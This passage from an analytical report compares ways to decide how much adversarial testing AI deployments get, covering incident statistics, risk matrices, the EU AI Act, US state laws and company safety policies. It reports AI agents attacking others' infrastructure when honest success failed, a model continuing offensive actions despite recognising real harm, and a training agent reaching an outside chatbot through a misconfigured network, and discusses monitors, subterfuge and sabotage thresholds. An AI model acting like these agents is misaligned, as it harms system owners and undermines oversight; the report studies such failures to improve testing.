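Counting high scores across unrelated failures is crude. Some of the investigations allow better comparisons because more of the conditions stayed the same.

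According to OpenAI's report, as quoted by CyberScoop, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when it runs with ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt. A test of the bare model could therefore overstate the danger of the public product by a factor of 100, and a test of the public product could understate the danger of internal use by as much. But the software and prompt changed together, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from either one, or from autonomy or affordances.

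Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems (22%) in the hacking evaluation. OpenAI found that these accounted for 93% of the problems discussed on the agents' message board. When agents couldn't succeed honestly, they kept going and looked for other ways to succeed. None of the seven variables measures whether a task is possible, but testers can easily set an impossible one. C's testers could ask it to recover files from a disk that no longer works, then watch whether it gives up or starts trying other people's passwords.

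The models also seem to have differed in their tendencies. METR and Redwood Research, two research nonprofits, examined about 1,300 transcripts, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that some 700 agents joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity and an unreleased model for most of the rest, although OpenAI describes the two as comparable in scale. These shares don't establish that the unreleased model was about 19 times as dangerous, because that comparison also requires the number of runs for each model. If 95% of the agents used the unreleased model, the shares would show no difference between the two.

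Anthropic ran something closer to an experiment by editing the record of one incident to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. Anthropic reports that the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions. It adds that its models worked alone, stayed within their assigned exercises and never tried to hide the evidence, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. SecurityWeek reports that in the fourth incident, the model treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning and raised the possibility that they belonged to somebody else in only 1%.

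These results suggest that a model's tendencies matter as much as its abilities. But an owner learns about tendencies mainly by testing, so they aren't a good eighth variable for setting the budget. Bad tendencies found in the first tests are a good reason to extend it.

### Deployments that did not fail

The table contains only failures, so it can't show that any variable predicts failure. Autonomy was high in 75% of the cases. Whether that is a warning sign depends on how common high autonomy is among all deployments. If f is the share of failures with high autonomy and s is the share of all deployment-hours with high autonomy, highly autonomous systems fail more often than others by a factor of

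f(1 − s) / (s(1 − f))

A deployment-hour is one hour of operation by one deployment. If f is 0.75 and a tenth of deployment-hours are highly autonomous, highly autonomous systems fail 27 times as often per deployment-hour as the rest. If three quarters are highly autonomous, the two groups fail equally often, and if nine tenths are, highly autonomous systems fail a third as often as the rest. Nobody has published s, the share of deployment-hours that are highly autonomous, and eight hand-picked cases give a poor estimate of f.

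Which incidents get reported also depends on who looks for them. Anthropic found its first three incidents when a rival's disclosure prompted it to search, and the fourth when it searched more widely. A company that never checked its logs would report fewer incidents. Another Fortune (2026) article says outside researchers concluded that OpenAI's agents had run a message board on a German wiki. OpenAI apparently chose not to disclose this. Incident-reporting laws may lead companies to disclose more failures, but only those they have noticed.

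Severity is the variable the sample tests least well. As far as anyone has reported, none of the eight incidents came close to California's thresholds for a catastrophe. Even if no AI catastrophe happened anywhere in 2025 and 2026, the underlying rate could be as high as 1.5 a year by the rule of three, assuming it was constant. It probably wasn't, since the models of late 2026 can do far more damage than those of early 2025.

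### Rates by level of access

A proper test would compare incidents per deployment-hour at different levels of access, with autonomy, capability and the kind of task recorded separately. Participating companies would also have to search equally hard for incidents, which they could check by planting known failures in their logs and counting how many each company finds.

The amount of data needed is large but feasible. Suppose agents with wide access cause two incidents per 100,000 hours and agents with narrow access cause one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level, researchers would need about 2.5 million hours of each kind, in which they would expect to see about 75 incidents in total. That is about 285 agents of each kind running around the clock for a year, which a large developer could easily supply from its own operations. The same method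 could not measure catastrophes, because there will hopefully never be enough of them to compare.

Public incident databases can't supply these rates because they collect reports of failures, and even a complete collection would leave out the hours in which similar agents worked without trouble. The AI Incident Database, for example, lists the Replit deletion as incident 1152, with five reports attached (AI Incident Database's *Replit* page). The descriptions can also be unreliable. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry with an AI-generated summary, refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin got the data back, so a severity rating based on the entry would be too high.

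Anthropic's review of its own evaluations comes much closer, because it also counted the runs that went well. It found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. With so few incidents, chance alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 6 per 100,000 runs. The choice of denominator matters even more. Four incidents among the 481 million transcripts in the wider search would be about one in 120 million. The one-in-47,000 figure is more useful because Anthropic limited that review to runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, while the larger collection presumably includes many transcripts in which it couldn't.

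## How laws, standards and company policies combine the variables

Nobody can calculate how much weight to give each variable until someone measures incident rates at each level of access. Regulators and companies still have to write rules, and many of their rules use more than one variable. The way a rule combines variables can matter as much as which ones it uses.

### Four ways to combine variables

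- A single gate has one condition, such as a number of users, and demands extra testing from every deployment that meets it.
- A matrix puts two variables on the sides of a table and gives a class in each cell. MIL-STD-882E does this with severity and the software's degree of control.
- A points score awards points for each variable and adds them up, as Common Criteria does for the difficulty of an attack.
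- A highest-class rule grades a deployment on each variable separately and applies the strictest grade. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *FIPS 200* (2006) requires federal agencies to do this. They rate the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and protect the system according to the highest of the three ratings.

A threshold is easy to check, but deployments just above and just below it get very different treatment, while all deployments above it get the same treatment.

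Under a highest-class rule, a good grade on one variable can't cancel a bad grade on another. But each variable that the rule's author adds can only move deployments upwards. If a fifth of deployments reached the top class on each of seven independent variables, 79% would reach it on at least one. A gate that requires several conditions together has the opposite problem, since only 0.16% of deployments would meet four such conditions at once. (Variables that rise together would make both figures less extreme.)

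Adding up points can let several unimportant factors outweigh an important one. Suppose an owner scores severity, codebase size, number of users and volume of use from 1 to 5 each. B, the refund agent, might get 1, 5, 3 and 3, for a total of 12. C, the hospital server agent, might get 5, 2, 1 and 3, for a total of 11. B would get slightly more testing, although its expected loss in the earlier examples was $12,000 a year and C's was $1 million.

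The terms in the model of expected harm multiply, so adding ordinary scores gives the wrong answer, but adding the terms' logarithms is equivalent to multiplying them. If each point stands for a factor of ten, B's terms add up to 4.1 and C's to 6.0, which puts them in the correct order and about the correct distance apart. But the owner has to estimate every term, and can't award points for codebase size without knowing how much it changes the chance of failure.

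### Cox's case against matrices

Cox (2008) found in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical matrix, which rates hazards by probability and severity, can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is that very different hazards can share a cell. Under MIL-STD-882E, for example, an agent that could lose $90,000 at a time gets the same index as B, which can lose $50.

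A matrix can also put hazards in the wrong order. Take one with two rows and two columns, which divides both probability and loss at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Hazard | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.14 | Low, because both values are below 0.5 |
| Y | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.035 | Medium, because the loss is above 0.5 |

X has four times the expected loss of Y but a lower rating. In both rows, probability and loss add up to 0.75. Cox showed that when this is true of all the hazards, every hazard rated medium has a smaller expected loss than every hazard rated low, so a manager who followed the matrix would do worse than one who chose at random. The example is artificial, but the worst harms are often the rarest, and attackers fool B far more often than they fool C.

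Cox also objected that categorising an uncertain loss takes judgement, so two careful raters can reach opposite results. And a category doesn't show where the next dollar would reduce risk most, which an owner with a testing budget wants to know.

Defenders of matrices can reply that better design removes some of these faults. Cox worked out conditions that at least ensure every hazard in the top class is larger than every hazard in the bottom class. *Recommendations on the use and design of risk matrices* (Duijm, 2015) advises on scaling the categories and proposes replacing the cells with a continuous diagram when people know the probability and the consequence fairly precisely.

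AI deployers seldom know the probability that well, but they usually know the severity and autonomy before testing starts, which is an advantage of a matrix that uses those two. The matrix doesn't calculate expected loss, so an owner should use it to decide which deployments need a closer look and then estimate the loss for those. Cox's criticism applies most strongly when a manager treats the colour of a cell as the final answer.

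### The EU's list of uses

The EU AI Act has separate criteria for regulating uses of AI and general-purpose models. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The provider of a high-risk system must test it against metrics chosen in advance and make it resistant to outsiders' attempts to change its behaviour.

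These duties don't apply yet. According to the law firm White & Case's guide *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a July 2026 amendment postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. They were postponed partly because many of the technical standards are unfinished.

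A list of uses is a rough way to rate severity. Of the four invented deployments, C and D could do the most damage, but the Act's requirements for listed uses might apply to neither. The education entry covers decisions such as admissions and marking, so it probably excludes A, the homework chatbot, unless a school uses A to grade pupils. B is not on the list. C would qualify under critical infrastructure only if it is a safety component in running the hospital's servers and those servers count as critical digital infrastructure, and it is doubtful that they do. The Act exempts research on a system before its release, which probably excludes D, the group of research agents.

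### The EU's presumption about models

The Act distinguishes general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" from those that don't. Article 51, in the text at ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The earlier example model, with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is below the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it above the threshold.

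The provider can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. For that decision, the Commission considers the criteria in Annex XIII, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* and artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduce. They include most of the variables compared so far:

| Criteria in Annex XIII | Variable |
|---|---|
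| Number of parameters, size or quality of training data, training compute | Training compute |
| Kinds of input and output, benchmark results, ability to learn new tasks | Capability |
| Level of autonomy | Autonomy |
| Tools the model has access to | Affordances |
| Reach among businesses, number of registered end-users | Number of users |

The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This presumption counts towards a designation but doesn't settle it. The annex gives no weights for its criteria, and *Recital 111*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for an overall assessment. The European Commission adds in its guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

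This combination of a fixed threshold and a discretionary override makes sense. Most developers can tell from their own records whether they exceed the threshold, and the Commission can still use the override to include a small distilled model that is unusually capable. But the Commission has to learn about such a model first, and a developer can't be sure in advance how the Commission will weigh 10,000 business users against the model's lack of tools.

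### Testing under the Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with state-of-the-art methods and to carry out and document adversarial testing. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to a timeline from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, describes these duties in more detail. Companies can sign it or show another way that they comply with the Act.

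Signatories to the code must test for each systemic risk, look for both known dangers and unexpected behaviour, and try to draw out a model's abilities as effectively as a realistic attacker could. The code sets no number of hours or attempts, but evaluators need enough time, staff, computing power and access. Signatories must also test whether their safeguards hold under attacks such as jailbreaks. The more the decision to accept a risk relies on those safeguards, the more thorough this testing must be.

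That last requirement is a sensible way to set the amount of testing. If a model could give serious help with a biological weapon and only a classifier prevents it, the case for releasing the model depends on that classifier, so testers should attack it hard.

Companies must normally bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as using their own. The code allows an exception if a company has searched for such evaluators early and failed to find any. It allows another if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the full process, or one that was on the market before the code appeared. To use this exception for a particular risk, the company must meet three conditions:

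1. It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
3. It knows of no difference in the model's design, capabilities, tendencies, affordances or safeguards that could increase the risk.

The company must also know enough about the reference model to make the comparison, and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

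A deployer could borrow this test for its own products. If C's owner moves to a slightly cheaper version of the same model and keeps the same tools and safeguards, it can probably reuse most of the old results. If the owner connects C to email, the third condition fails, even though the model hasn't changed. The test's weakness is that the company makes the comparison itself and saves money if it decides the old results still apply.

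OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company follows the code. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for doing so would no longer hold. That record could serve as a list of events that require new tests.

All these duties fall on the provider, which for a general-purpose model is normally its developer. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Few deployers use nearly that much. The owners of A and C both rent a model, so neither has to follow the code.

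### Three state laws and the case for regulating companies

California, New York and Illinois focus on large developers. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's. Anyone who trains such a model must publish some information about it and report serious incidents. The heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

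| Law | Main conditions | Duties that bear on testing |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; describe risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same two conditions, after amendments | Publish and follow a safety framework |
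| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, as in California | The same kind of framework; a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the two newer laws. None of the three laws sets an amount of adversarial testing. They require a large developer to explain how it decides when a model is dangerous and how it checks its safeguards, and then to do what it said. The developer therefore still chooses which variables determine how much it tests, although the Illinois audits will make it harder to neglect its own rules.

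The revenue condition is a step towards regulating companies instead of models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulators should go further and choose whom to regulate mainly by a property of the company, such as its spending on AI research. They argue that a fixed amount of compute becomes a worse guide as training methods change, and that much of the danger comes from a developer's internal work, security and decisions, which affect all its models.

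*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for auditing whole organisations. It points out that a model can cause harm without reaching an outside user, and that an evaluator who tests only one component can draw the wrong conclusion about the system. The Hugging Face break-in supports this argument, because tests of ChatGPT would not have revealed a flaw in OpenAI's package service.

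Revenue is a poor measure of danger, though. A new laboratory with $5 billion from investors and hardly any customers could train a highly capable model and avoid the heavier duties. A threshold based on research spending would cover that laboratory but could still miss a small company that distils a rival's model. Regulating companies also doesn't distinguish between products. A's owner and C's owner have no duties under these laws, however large they are, unless they train a frontier model themselves. A hospital group can therefore decide for itself how thoroughly to test an agent with administrator rights.

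### Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes settings

Anthropic combines several variables in one gate. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of July 2026 has a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which covers a system that meets all of these conditions:

- people rely on it heavily;
- it has extensive access to sensitive assets;
- it has at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals autonomously;
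- it has at least a moderate capacity for subterfuge, such as hiding what it is doing.

Together, these must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The system need not intend this. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first for systems that AI companies use internally, because those could influence how developers train their successors and what evidence people see about their safety. It may later apply to systems in government.

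Reliance affects the chance that nobody stops a failure, though it isn't one of the seven variables. If D's researchers use its agents to write safety evaluations and rarely check the results, a biased evaluation could go unnoticed for months. Researchers who only use D for suggestions will repeat much of the work themselves and probably notice the bias.

Requiring every condition makes sense here because the lack of any one limits the damage. An agent with wide access but no ability to hide its actions will probably get caught, and an agent that can hide its actions but has no access can't sabotage much. The drawback is that a system that is extreme on three conditions can escape the rule if somebody rates it slightly too low on the fourth. Subterfuge is the condition most likely to be underrated, since a model that is good at it may also be good at looking harmless.

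Anthropic recommends to the industry that a developer whose system crosses the threshold make a strong argument that the system won't carry out such sabotage. At first, the argument may rest mainly on what the system can't do. As that becomes harder to show, Anthropic expects developers to add restrictions on access, code review, monitoring, and evidence that the model doesn't tend to deceive people. For its own systems, Anthropic plans to describe their abilities, tendencies and monitoring, and the overall risk, in its Risk Reports. The reports must cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, and D nearly fits that description.

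OpenAI has three tiers for loss of control and describes them as mostly exploratory. The tiers depend on a model's autonomy, its ability to deceive and its potential to act without permission. A tier 2 model works about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several methods of detection. The tiers don't account for where the model works, so D's model would have the same tier on the training cluster and on a laptop with no network, while Anthropic's conditions would separate the two.

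### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI takes the setting into account in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which describes its safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The company requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives a longer summary in Japanese.

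| Stage | Setting | Main protection | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments without internet access | Containment and monitoring | Teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to escape |
| Internal use | Internet, staff messages, source code and company systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Tests of whether the model evades restrictions and whether monitors can catch it; replays of past coding work |
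| Public release | Many more users, tasks and settings, including hostile users | Alignment, classifiers and later investigations | Further safety tests; automated attacks on the most advanced models; outside testers for the most capable |

Alignment here means that the model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm during research, partly because the models haven't finished their safety training. Research can also involve larger teams of agents than the public gets. 日本時事新聞 cites 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

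The stages are useful because several variables change together when a model moves from one to the next. Affordances increase sharply when employees start using a model outside its isolated environment, and the numbers of users and attackers increase sharply at public release. The stage also helps determine what to attack. While a model is still in isolation, time spent trying to break out of the environment is far more useful than time spent jailbreaking the model.

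An incident in September tested the first stage. An agent in training used a misconfigured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. It can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but this doesn't shorten the time people take to decide what to do, which caused most of the delay in September.

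OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from the same month, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would add checks within the research stage, where a model could otherwise become much more capable over months of training before its next review.

Stages give little guidance on how much testing to do within each one. A product that answers questions about fractions and one that runs a hospital's servers can both be at the public stage.

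### Assurance levels for audits

Brundage and colleagues propose grading the depth of an audit. Their four AI Assurance Levels show how much confidence an outsider can place in the auditors' conclusions:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. The auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess particular systems.
- Level 2 gives auditors more non-public information, requires them to take less on trust, and looks at risk across the company.
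- Levels 3 and 4 go further in both respects. At level 4, the auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

The proposal is to start all frontier AI at level 1, with the aim that the most advanced developers reach level 2 soon. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4, because the necessary methods and organisations don't exist.

They define AI as "frontier" if it is no more than a year behind the best available. This threshold moves automatically as the technology improves, whereas a legislature or regulator has to update a figure such as 10²⁵. However, a dangerous system can drop out of the category just by getting older, even if it is as capable as before.

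Under these levels, "more testing" means more access and more independence, much as the step from Level B to Level A in aviation mostly adds independent checks. This approach fits the earlier evidence on jailbreaks better than counting hours does. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to list the assumptions they depend on and to lapse when one stops being true.

Some companies are already experimenting with giving outside evaluators deeper access. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment at OpenAI's premises. The arrangements cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This looks like a move from level 1 towards level 2, though OpenAI doesn't describe it in those terms.

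### Four deployments under five rules

Suppose the owners of A, B, C and D share 1,000 hours of testing. As before, D has 100,000 lines of surrounding code and C has 20,000. Training took 10²⁴ operations for B's model, 2 × 10²⁶ for the model that A and C share, and 10²⁷ for D's. Each of the first three rules in the table divides the hours in proportion to its variable. The matrix comes from MIL-STD-882E and is applied loosely here, to systems it wasn't written for. Its strictest index is 1.

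| | Lines of code | Number of users | Training compute | Severity-by-autonomy matrix | Anthropic's high-stakes threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Homework chatbot | 2 hours | 996 hours | 143 hours | 3 | Not met |
| B. Refund agent | 941 hours | 4 hours | Under 1 hour | 4 | Not met |
| C. Server-maintenance agent | 9 hours | 2 seconds | 143 hours | 1 | Not met |
| D. Research agents | 47 hours | None | 714 hours | 1 | Met |

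A real organisation would probably use a few broad classes instead of strict proportions, which would make the hours less extreme but leave the order much the same.

B ranks first only by lines of code. Most of its two million lines belong to the rest of the shop, and the $50 limit applies regardless of the number of lines.

Allocating testing by number of users gives A almost all of it, but the matrix gives A only index 3. A's worst outcome, a student's death, is catastrophic, but A only provides information, which a person must act on before harm occurs. That rating is the least certain in the table, because the standard was written for trained operators, not distressed teenagers. The matrix also doesn't account for volume. In the earlier example, A's wrong answers about student loans cost $26 million a year, 26 times C's expected loss, yet the matrix puts C two classes higher. This ranking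 is more reasonable than it looks, because testers can find those wrong answers with a few hundred questions, while attacks on C take far longer to rule out.

A and C run the same model, so allocating hours by training compute gives them the same number. The matrix treats them differently because C acts autonomously on systems that patients depend on.

D gets no testing hours if they are allocated by number of users, and the most if they are allocated by training compute. Allocating by compute gives a sensible result here only because the laboratory's strongest model is also the one that took the most compute to train. If the laboratory distilled it into a model that took a hundredth of the compute to train, D's share would fall from 714 hours to 24, although its agents would have the same access and perhaps most of the same ability.

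The matrix puts C and D together at index 1 because its highest severity category starts at one death or $10 million and has no upper limit. Anthropic's threshold separates them. People rely on both systems and give them wide access, but D might make a global catastrophe more likely by interfering with the training of a stronger model, while C would not do so by wiping a hospital's records. An owner who used only Anthropic's threshold would therefore give C the same priority as B, even though C could kill patients.

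The last two columns also don't specify how many hours of testing to do. Index 1 calls for "in-depth" tests, and Anthropic's threshold calls for a strong argument. C's owner knows from the matrix that the agent belongs in the strictest class, but still has to decide whether to test it for 100 hours or 1,000, and whether the testers should spend that time on planted log entries, the approval process or the backups.
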